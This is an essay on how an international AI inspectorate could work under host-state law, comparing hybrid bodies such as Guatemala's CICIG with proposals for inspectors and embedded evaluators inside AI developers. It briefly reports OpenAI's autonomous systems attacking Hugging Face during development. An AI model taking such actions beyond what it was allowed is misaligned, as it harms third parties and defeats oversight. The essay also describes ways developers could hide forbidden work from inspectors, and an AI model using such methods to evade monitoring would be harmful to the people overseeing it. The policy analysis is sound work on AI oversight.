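# How an International AI Inspectorate Could Work Inside National Legal Systems: Lessons from Hybrid Commissions and Courts

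## What hybrid bodies are and why they bear on AI inspection

An inspector who works for an international organisation in a company's office is subject to the law of the country where that office is. The country's government issues the inspector's visa, decides what the company has to show, and can later withdraw its permission. Several proposals would place such inspectors inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, to check what those companies do against agreed rules. The inspectors would form an AI inspectorate, which would depend every day on a government that could refuse, obstruct or expel it.

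International staff have worked under that condition for more than twenty years, mostly in criminal justice. One of the best-known examples is CICIG (its Spanish initials), a UN-backed commission in Guatemala that investigated criminal networks with ties to the state from 2007 until the government forced it out in 2019. Lawyers and political scientists call such bodies hybrid. A hybrid body is a commission or court that combines international and national authority, law or staff and works on the cases of one country, called the host state.

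### Between a national regulator and an international court

A national parliament creates a purely national regulator, the treasury pays for it and domestic courts review what it does. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda were at the opposite end of the range. The UN Security Council set them up in 1993 and 1994 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states without their consent. Both sat outside the countries concerned, in The Hague and in Arusha, Tanzania. The distance made evidence and witnesses hard to reach and drove up the cost, according to *Options for Justice* (2018), the Open Society Justice Initiative's handbook for people who design such courts.

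Hybrid bodies fall between national and international ones, with no sharp borders. *Improving Hybrid Tribunal Design* (Bennetch, Sellers and McGuire, 2016) describes a continuum on which no single feature makes a tribunal hybrid. The International Crimes Database's *Hybrid* page identifies mixed tribunals by how they were established, whether they cover both national and international crimes, and whether local and foreign staff work in them together. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States*, from the UN's human rights office (UNHCHR), adds that hybrid courts usually work where the crimes occurred.

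These features do not always occur together. The court that tried leaders of Cambodia's Khmer Rouge belonged to the Cambodian court system and had a majority of Cambodian judges, yet the Asser Institute's *Hybrid courts* page counts it as hybrid because foreign judges sat beside them. CICIG worked entirely under Guatemalan law and in Guatemalan courts, but was hybrid because of its founding treaty and its staff.

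In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, Ciorciari also distinguishes hybrid bodies from technical advisers, who help officials govern, and from lenders such as the International Monetary Fund. A lender can attach conditions so tight that it practically dictates a policy, but it never holds the formal authority to make the decision. Ciorciari uses the term "sovereignty sharing" for arrangements in which a government lets outsiders exercise authority that it normally reserves for its own officials. The same distinction applies to AI inspection. A foreign expert whom a company invites to comment on a safety report is an adviser, while an inspector who can legally require the company to hand over its training records exercises public authority.

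A new body's place on the continuum depends a good deal on the host country. The Open Society Justice Initiative finds that designers have leaned towards the international end where local courts were weak, the country was unsafe or the government was unwilling to act. They have leaned towards the domestic end where courts and prosecutors were competent, or where people remembered colonial rule and distrusted foreigners. Since the 1990s governments have also come to prefer lighter and more domestic designs. The countries that host frontier AI developers have working courts and experienced regulators, so an AI inspectorate that followed this pattern would sit close to the domestic end, with international staff working through a national office.

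### Commissions, courts and evidence teams

Investigating commissions build cases and leave the trial to national courts. They use neither foreign judges nor international criminal law, and their powers vary widely. *The Causes and Effects of Hybrid Anti-impunity Commissions* (Reinold 2020) compares four of them in Latin America. Guatemala's commission, CICIG, could open an investigation on its own initiative. To prosecute, it had to join a case as a complementary prosecutor (*querellante adhesivo*), who may act beside the public prosecutor but cannot replace that office. The Honduran commission needed Honduran partners even to investigate, and the one planned for Ecuador could only give advice and receive complaints.

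Mixed courts go further, because they convict and sentence people. Ciorciari counts nine since the end of the Cold War, including courts in Sierra Leone, Bosnia and the Central African Republic. The main dispute in founding one can be over who controls the bench. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, resisted a UN-led court and in 2003 agreed only to one in which the UN's participants were the minority.

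Evidence and inspection teams collect material, check it and report, but they do not prosecute or judge. The UN General Assembly created such a body for Syria in December 2016, when the Security Council could not agree on a court. In Mexico, a group of international experts audited the state's own investigation of an atrocity. The Open Society Justice Initiative suggests that a mandate as limited as the Mexican one may sometimes be the most that is politically possible.

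An AI inspectorate would have the same task as this last type of team, but its daily work would be more like a commission's, since its staff would spend years inside one country asking for documents that powerful people would rather withhold. The courts are relevant because their founders had to decide who has the final word when international and national members disagree.

### The legal terms

Host-state consent is the host state's agreement to the body's presence and powers. A state can give it by treaty, statute, constitutional amendment or executive act alone, and the choice affects how easily a later government can withdraw it. Ecuador's president, Lenín Moreno, announced the country's anti-corruption commission by decree in 2019. That was quick, but analysts whom Reinold cites feared that a president could dissolve it just as quickly.

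The mandate is the set of tasks, powers and time limits that the founders give the body. It can be very narrow. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, for example, was set up to deal only with the assassination of former prime minister Rafiq Hariri and connected attacks. Often the problem with a mandate is that it is vague. Ciorciari observes that partners who want different things tend to sign ambiguous texts that both can accept at the time but later quarrel over.

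A host agreement is the treaty or contract that fixes the body's powers, immunities, funding, duration and termination. Guatemala's agreement with the United Nations (2006) is an example. The government supplied the offices, and foreign donors covered the running costs through voluntary contributions. The two parties were to settle disputes by negotiation or another method they both agreed on, so neither could take the other to court against its will. The agreement came into force on 4 September 2007 with the approval of Guatemala's Congress, according to a letter from President Otto Pérez Molina (United Nations, 2015). It ran for two years, and the parties could extend it in writing. Under a renewal clause like this, the mandate lapses unless both sides act to extend it, so a government that wants to be rid of the body can let the term run out without breaking the treaty.

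Privileges and immunities protect the body's staff, premises and papers from arrest, lawsuits and seizure. CICIG was a body outside the UN, so its founders wrote these protections into the agreement. The commissioner had a diplomat's immunities. International staff could not be arrested, and nobody could sue them over what they said or did in their work, even after they left. The police could not search the commission's offices or seize its documents. The protections were for the commission's benefit, not the individual's, so the UN Secretary-General could lift the commissioner's immunity, and the commissioner could lift that of the staff. Legal immunity covered only international personnel. Guatemalan employees had the government's promise to protect them from threats and reprisals, which protects them less when the threat comes from the government. An AI inspectorate would surely want to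 hire local engineers, so it would face the same difference in protection between international and local staff.

### Why a state agrees, and what it pays

Governments have admitted such bodies partly to gain credibility. Guatemala's president Alfonso Portillo, who signed the accord for CICIG's failed predecessor, had come to power with the help of the old military guard and had little standing on human rights. Reinold reports that advisers urged him to become a champion of the cause, and that supporting the commission looked like an easy way to do so. Research on human rights treaties, which Reinold also discusses, has similarly found that repressive governments sign because signing brings respectability and enforcement is rare. This should worry anyone planning an inspectorate, because a host that signs for appearances has strong reason to resist once inspectors find a problem.

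Other governments have lacked the means to govern. Stephen Krasner's *Sharing Sovereignty*, an early statement of the idea, starts from the premise that existing tools for helping badly governed states were inadequate. In the Solomon Islands, militias were draining the treasury through extortion when the government asked for help in 2003. According to Matanock's *Governance Delegation Agreements* (2014), an Australian-led mission of more than 2,000 soldiers, police and other staff then took over much of the work of restoring order. The mission faced a review every year, and the islands' parliament could end it by majority vote.

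Governments may also consent because of outside pressure. The United States and several European governments funded CICIG, lobbied for it and defended it, and Washington could use its large aid programme as leverage. Ciorciari concludes that most arrangements of this kind were unequal bargains with governments that depended on foreign support. Such consent is legally valid but politically weak. As the state recovers, or its foreign backers turn to other matters, its leaders find it easier to withdraw, which they always had the right to do.

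Scholars use the term "sovereignty cost" for what the state gives up. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, explains that the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik used it to mean "the surrender of national discretion", while Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal extended it to cover everything from a different outcome on one issue to deep intrusion into the state. Hathaway finds that too broad, because every treaty that changed a state's behaviour at all would then carry a sovereignty cost. It is more useful here to define a sovereignty cost narrowly, as a state's loss of control over decisions inside its own system of authority, such as who may question an official, open a file or bring a charge.

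Hathaway argues that consent removes much of the conflict between delegation and sovereignty, and that a state which delegates power is often using its sovereignty. She was responding to the "New Sovereigntists", a group of American legal scholars who object that delegation moves power from elected lawmakers to distant officials whom citizens cannot hold to account. Several frontier AI developers are American companies, so an inspectorate would meet this objection early. Hathaway's reply is strongest for a state that had a real choice, while Ciorciari's doubts about the quality of consent apply more strongly to a government in crisis that is dealing with the donors who fund it.

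Host states also give up different amounts of authority, and Reinold ranks several missions on this basis. Kosovo gave up the most to EULEX, the European Union's rule-of-law mission, whose staff could overrule local authorities and run cases without them. CICIG comes next, followed by the Honduran mission. The commissions in El Salvador and Ecuador rank last, with no delegated authority.

Scholars disagree about whether a state gets better results by giving outsiders more authority. Matanock argues that outsiders with full authority do better at complex tasks, because they can use their own structures and do not have to coordinate with a weak state's offices. Reinold points to EULEX as a counterexample. The EU's own auditors judged its results poor in 2012, which Reinold attributes to staff having little reason to train local prosecutors they could bypass. CICIG could not bypass local prosecutors,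 so it helped choose and train a special unit of them in Guatemala.

Neither side has much evidence. Reinold compares three missions in three very different countries and calls the result preliminary. Matanock compares fifteen post-war cases in which UN peacekeepers came by consent with fifteen similar cases without them. War returned in four of the cases with peacekeepers and nine of those without. This suggests that missions help in general, but it doesn't show whether full authority works better than partial authority. Reinold and Matanock also both ask whether a mission repaired the host's legal system. An AI inspectorate would instead have to find out whether a company is telling the truth, so its access to records and people would matter more than its effect on local institutions.

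Matanock's other finding, that stronger states hand over less authority, is a harder problem for an AI inspectorate. Papua New Guinea, which was better able to govern itself than the Solomon Islands, resisted Australia's offer in the same period and accepted only joint authority. The states with frontier AI developers are much stronger than either. They have their own money and police, and few outsiders can press them. Of the three motives, only borrowed credibility might still apply to them, because a government cannot convince a rival on its word alone that its companies are keeping to an agreement, but an outside inspector might.

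### The cases

Eight of the nine cases below concern crime or corruption, and the ninth concerns chemical weapons. None of these bodies inspected AI, but they are relevant because they involve outsiders using official powers where a government could stop them.

- Guatemala's CICIG is the main case, because it had the widest powers of the Latin American commissions, and a president whose circle it was investigating ended it.
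- Honduras accepted a weaker commission from the Organization of American States in 2016 and let it lapse four years later, which makes it a test of whether narrower powers buy a longer life.
- El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, rushed a commission into being in 2019 under a constitution that reserves criminal investigation to the attorney general, and the case shows what happens when founders leave such a conflict unsettled.
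- Cambodia's Khmer Rouge court is here because the UN lent its name to an institution that it did not control.
- Lebanon's tribunal is the example of missing consent, since the Security Council imposed it after the country's divided politics blocked ratification.
- Kosovo hosted EULEX and later amended its constitution to create a court with international staff in The Hague, so it shows both the deepest grant of powers and a way to move sensitive work abroad.
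- Iraq let a UN team gather evidence of the crimes of Islamic State and then asked it to leave, which raises the question of who keeps the files.
- Ukraine gave foreign experts a part in choosing the judges of its anti-corruption court, a small power at a decisive point, and one that fits none of the three types neatly.
- The United States admits international chemical weapons inspectors to private plants, and although their organisation is fully international and not a hybrid body, this is the only case in which the host is a great power and the inspectors' business is with companies.

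## Proposals for inspectors inside AI developers, and the access that exists now

The proposals for AI inspectors have not yet been put into practice. Since the autumn of 2026 a few outsiders have had desks inside two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are there at the companies' invitation, under private contracts, and no law gives them a right to stay. Comparing this access with the proposals gives a rough idea of how much a host state would have to agree to.

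### Whole-lab inspection

The most far-reaching design appeared in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026. It argues that the United States and China could verify a joint slowdown in AI development today, with no new technology, by sending people into each other's companies, an approach it calls whole-lab inspection.

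The inspectors would start with read-only accounts on the company's systems, giving them access to its code, work logs, internal messages and compute telemetry (a record of what its chips are doing). Most of this material already exists, because AI companies save logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Nobody could read it all, so the inspectors would use AI agents to search it and refer anything suspicious to a person. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones the inspectors trusted.

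Inspectors would also work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could examine hardware by hand and question employees. What they looked for would depend on the rules. If the two governments had banned AI systems from designing their successors without human direction, inspectors would identify the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research into stronger models. They could also limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised and stop those agents from launching training runs. If the rule concerned post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model in particular skills, inspectors would measure how much the model had improved and check which skills the training data targeted.

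None of that would reveal an undeclared laboratory, so the plan includes a count of chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and production is hard to hide. Governments would require those companies to hand over production and sales records, then compare the total with the computing power at declared projects. They would also use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

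The weakness of this method is that the logs belong to the company under inspection. A developer could hide a forbidden job by giving it an innocent name or discussing it in a private channel. If the search agents were also the developer's, it would control the tool used to look for its violations. The remedy is for inspectors to work on site and interview employees, since many of them would have to keep the same secret. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors would probably succeed, but nobody has tried the method on a company that was hiding something.

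The AI Frontiers commentary also contains very little law. It does not specify who would admit the inspectors, what would protect them from arrest, or what would happen if an employee refused to answer. If either country refused or withdrew access, the commentary proposes coercion through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, or cyberattacks on training runs. Washington and Beijing could threaten these measures, but an international body could not do so after the host sent its staff home.

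### Continuous monitoring with inspections as backstop

Another design, from Uppsala University in Sweden, relies much less on having inspectors on site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Under some treaties the states inspect each other, and under others an institution does it for them. Bilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time and multilateral treaties 47.4% of the time. Two states can manage mutual visits, but a large group cannot easily coordinate hundreds of them, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

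Thirty-three treaties is a small sample, and more than half of the multilateral cases had no institutional inspectors. A deal between the United States and China alone would be bilateral, and on this record the two would most likely send their own officials, as AI Frontiers proposes, rather than use an international inspectorate. An international inspectorate becomes more likely if other states insist on taking part in the agreement.

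One of the bilateral precedents resembles the AI case because it placed inspectors from a country's main rival at a private company. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, an American company. Both teams checked what left the plants for banned missiles, but AI inspectors would have to go inside and judge the purpose of the work.

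Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They propose that AI inspectors also start with remote monitoring. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any telemetry companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

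The Uppsala design adds an unusual form of challenge inspection. Normally, one state demands such an inspection of another at short notice because it suspects a breach, but states have tended not to do so when the suspect has a powerful patron. Under this design, an anomaly in computing activity would trigger the inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation. That removes one political obstacle but creates another, because the members would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly. The host would also still have to let the inspectors in.

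The three acknowledge that the comparison with weapons has limits. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous and cannot simply test for a substance. AI also changes every six to 24 months, much faster than inspection protocols usually do. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and developers would want to hire any inspector skilled enough to catch their violations.

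Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may refuse an agreement if they cannot check whether the others comply. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them to human methods such as whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Whole-lab inspection would in effect rely on the human methods while the hardware is being developed.

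The idea of an international AI agency is older than these surveys. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rather create a new organisation than give the nuclear agency extra duties. They would model it on the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, largely because of how that inspectorate deals with industry.

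### Outside evaluators as guests of the companies

The access that exists in December 2026 dates from one week in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and former colleagues echoed it. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly and promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators were to have desks, badges, access to training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Within hours Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

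Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI developers. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do damage earlier, while the company is using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot see. Apollo, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, cites a recent case in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of the final version could have caught it.

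On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum asks companies to choose independent evaluators who keep editorial control and to admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, with redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. Companies should protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Evaluators should also have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

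Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff began working inside the company on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive material.

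A month later, OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff get six weeks on site, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides every request for further access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that worry Apollo most. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

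Apollo's own pilot is longer, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

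Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

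A sharper criticism concerns the evaluators' own independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the Forum's twelve member organisations to a small network of shared donors and people who have moved between the organisations and the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's written standard on independence overlooks pending job offers and cannot deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back. That hope matters most for an inspectorate, because an evaluator on a six-week pilot who wants a longer one is in much the same position as a commission whose two-year mandate the host can let lapse. One partial remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the company. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has itself suggested a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers,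 so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

### What METR could report

METR's first review of Anthropic predates the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, was low as of July. METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or cut any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

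The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Even their light review of the confidential text turned up examples, left out of the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

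By November METR had access to much more material but less freedom to publish it. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

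Anthropic redacted information that might help a competitor, even though it had invited and chosen its evaluators itself. A developer facing whole-lab inspection by a rival state would surely hold back more. This is a reason to doubt the argument in AI Frontiers that foreign inspectors would do developers little harm because staff change jobs constantly and spies can steal most secrets anyway.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

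Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, without the developer's invitation. It may do so when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to determine whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

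The power has applied only since 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has begun an evaluation. Article 92 also covers less than the September promises did. It provides for access to models and code, but not for workspace at the company or access to its messages. It mainly covers models on the European market, which leaves out much of the internal use that worries Apollo.

The power is relevant to an inspectorate because the Commission can use it without the consent of the United States, which has never given it. American developers accept the power because they want European customers. The need to sell in a market can therefore give a foreign authority some access to a company without the home government's agreement. It does not let that authority enter a building in California, and a developer could escape the power altogether by leaving the European market.

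### Where consent stands

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). His administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic's October announcement mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to keep that pledge.

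Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Some critics who favor regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company leading the race should not design the regulation.

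If Congress passed Amodei's plan, it would create only a domestic regime. That would still help an international body, because a national office with a legal right of entry could receive and escort foreign inspectors. Without such an office, the inspectors would depend, like METR, on the company's goodwill. There is already a modest precedent for involving a foreign government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with government institutes in both the United States and Britain.

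American export law could be another obstacle. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. It has since released newer ones. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, so a foreign inspector might need a licence to look at a model. A host agreement with the United States would have to address this.

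In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for cooperation, shared technology and common frameworks, which fall far short of letting American inspectors read a Chinese developer's logs. Talks in July 2026 touched on the dispute over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). A government that thinks another country is copying its companies' models will be slow to admit that country's inspectors.

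The European Union has been more willing to inspect than the other two, but it has claimed that power for its own institutions, not for a wider body. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits. That support would matter more if those countries were home to the leading developers.

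### The case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States should not want an AI arms control agreement at all. Arms control works by counting and capping things, and in their view AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that the things that matter, which are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, are not suited to inspections or ceilings.

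Their harsher, political argument is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 as a precedent. It spread civilian nuclear technology and training, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, they conclude that arms control fails between states with opposed aims, which are the states that need it.

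AI Frontiers does not mention Dodge and Hochberg, but it answers several of their objections. Its inspectors would read work logs and ask what a particular training job was for, rather than count models. That answers the point about the brief and the phishing campaign as long as the logs are accurate. Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence partly weakens their objection about computing power. They name lithography tools and advanced chip factories as the chokepoints through which America can slow China, and an industry that concentrated can also be audited. They are right that chokepoints still need enforcement, which would not be easy. But chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and counting them would be much better than nothing.

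Dodge and Hochberg expect American methods to leak to China and would refuse any arrangement that speeds this up. AI Frontiers also expects the leaks, but argues that they are not worth worrying about because they will happen anyway. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the people who hold the secrets still think them worth protecting. On who gains from a slowdown, AI Frontiers replies that unemployment, terrorism and rogue systems would hurt both countries whichever one built the technology, so each has its own reason to check on the other. The strength of that argument depends on how much Beijing believes in those dangers.

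The objection about unequal law is harder to meet. It is partly an argument for inspectors, since a state that cannot trust the other side's courts needs its own people there. But inspectors rely on the people they can talk to. An employee in Shenzhen who expects to be punished for a truthful answer will not give one, and the inspector cannot protect that employee afterwards. Even in San Francisco, where nobody faces prison for speaking candidly, OpenAI keeps a list of the staff its invited assessors may speak to freely.

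## Guatemala, 2003 to 2015: the legal design of CICIG and what it achieved

Guatemala rejected the first version of its commission in 2004 because foreign lawyers could have prosecuted Guatemalans without the public prosecutor. CICIG, which Congress approved three years later, could take part in a trial only alongside the public prosecutor. Despite these weaker powers, it helped bring down a sitting president in 2015.

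### The rejection of CICIACS

A truth commission blamed state forces for 93% of the human rights violations in Guatemala's civil war, which lasted from 1960 to 1996. The state did not dismantle its wartime intelligence and paramilitary units after the peace accords, according to *The International Commission Against Impunity in Guatemala* (2015), a report by the human rights group Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA). The units turned to organised crime and took over parts of the state, which kept their members out of prison.

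By 2002 these networks were threatening the organisations that wanted justice for wartime crimes. Those organisations asked for a modest commission, with three commissioners from the government, the UN and the Organization of American States. It would have six months to investigate the networks, publish a report and pass details in confidence to the public prosecutor. According to Ideas for Peace's *The Creation of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala*, the state's failure to carry out the peace accords also drove their campaign. *La ONU en la lucha contra la impunidad en Guatemala* (2004) reports that the foreign minister and the human rights ombudsman signed an accord on 13 March 2003 calling for such a body, known by its Spanish initials as CICIACS.

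UN officials doubted that another report would change much. The experts they sent to Guatemala that July concluded that the police and courts were too weak and too compromised to act on one. They proposed an autonomous UN prosecutor's office whose lawyers could investigate suspects and prosecute them in Guatemalan courts without the public prosecutor. The constitution assigned prosecution to the public prosecutor, but Guatemalan lawyers suggested getting around this by drafting the agreement as a human rights treaty, since Article 46 of the constitution gives such treaties precedence over domestic law.

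President Portillo's government signed the agreement to create CICIACS, the commission proposed before CICIG, on 7 January 2004, a week before leaving office. In May two committees of the new Congress recommended rejecting it because they said it usurped the prosecutor's authority and undermined sovereignty. Óscar Berger's new government asked the Constitutional Court for an advisory opinion, hoping that a favourable one would rescue the agreement. On 6 August the court held that the agreement was not a human rights treaty, and that the commission's independent power to investigate and prosecute was therefore unconstitutional, as were the immunities for Guatemalan citizens.

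In *Contra todos los pronósticos*, a history of CICIG for the Open Society Justice Initiative, Gavigan (2016) reports that Congress opposed international intervention itself, while the court held that only the public prosecutor had the power to prosecute. Redrafting could resolve the court's objection but not Congress's.

Vice President Eduardo Stein revived the plan in late 2005, and his team removed the commission's independent power to prosecute. Many of the human rights groups thought the new version was too weak but agreed not to oppose it in public. The government also refused immunity for Guatemalan staff, again on constitutional grounds. Guatemala and the UN signed the agreement on 12 December 2006.

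Congress might have let this agreement die too without the scandal that began in February 2007. Guatemalan police officers took part in the murder of three Salvadoran members of the Central American Parliament near the capital, and the arrested officers were then killed inside a maximum-security prison. The scandal shamed Berger's government into pushing ahead, according to International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018). In May the Constitutional Court decided that the new agreement was a human rights treaty and found nothing unconstitutional in it. The new text probably explains part of the court's change of position, but the court also had new judges. On 1 August, in the middle of a presidential campaign, 110 deputies voted for the agreement, five more than it needed.

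### The agreement, article by article

The agreement between Guatemala and the United Nations is short. It has fourteen articles, numbered up to fifteen because the drafters skipped Article 13.

Under Articles 1 and 2, CICIG was to find out how "illegal security groups and clandestine security organizations" worked and who financed them, help the state dismantle them and prosecute their members, and recommend reforms. A group fell within the definition if it broke the law to interfere with civil and political rights and either had links to state agents or could secure impunity for its crimes. The drafters used the language of human rights to satisfy the Constitutional Court, and they kept the definition loose because supporters wanted different things. Human rights groups wanted the commission to pursue military and police intelligence, while the government wanted help against organised crime,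 which the definition does not mention.

CICIG was not a UN body, although the Secretary-General appointed its commissioner and received periodic reports from him or her. Under Article 2, the commission had "complete functional independence". The UN's lawyers had classed it as a form of technical assistance, so the Secretary-General could sign the agreement without a General Assembly vote. This saved time but caused problems for years, because the UN Secretariat believed it had no legal basis to give the new commission security, administration or money. Until 2011 CICIG could not offer UN contracts, which made it harder to recruit experienced staff.

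Gavigan notes that independence also let CICIG avoid the UN's slow hiring and budget procedures and kept Guatemalan politicians from putting pressure on it through UN headquarters. But nobody outside the commission reviewed whom it investigated, how it spent about $15 million a year or what it negotiated with governments. The UN still had to deal with the consequences when the first two commissioners resigned. An AI inspectorate with the same freedom would hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and nobody outside it would check how it used them.

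Article 3 met the court's 2004 objection by letting CICIG file criminal complaints and join any criminal case within its mandate as a complementary prosecutor, a role that already existed in Guatemala's Code of Criminal Procedure. CICIG could then propose evidence and lines of inquiry, and go to the judge if the public prosecutor refused them. Zamora calls this arrangement "grafting" because it attaches international prosecutors to existing national courts instead of creating a new one.

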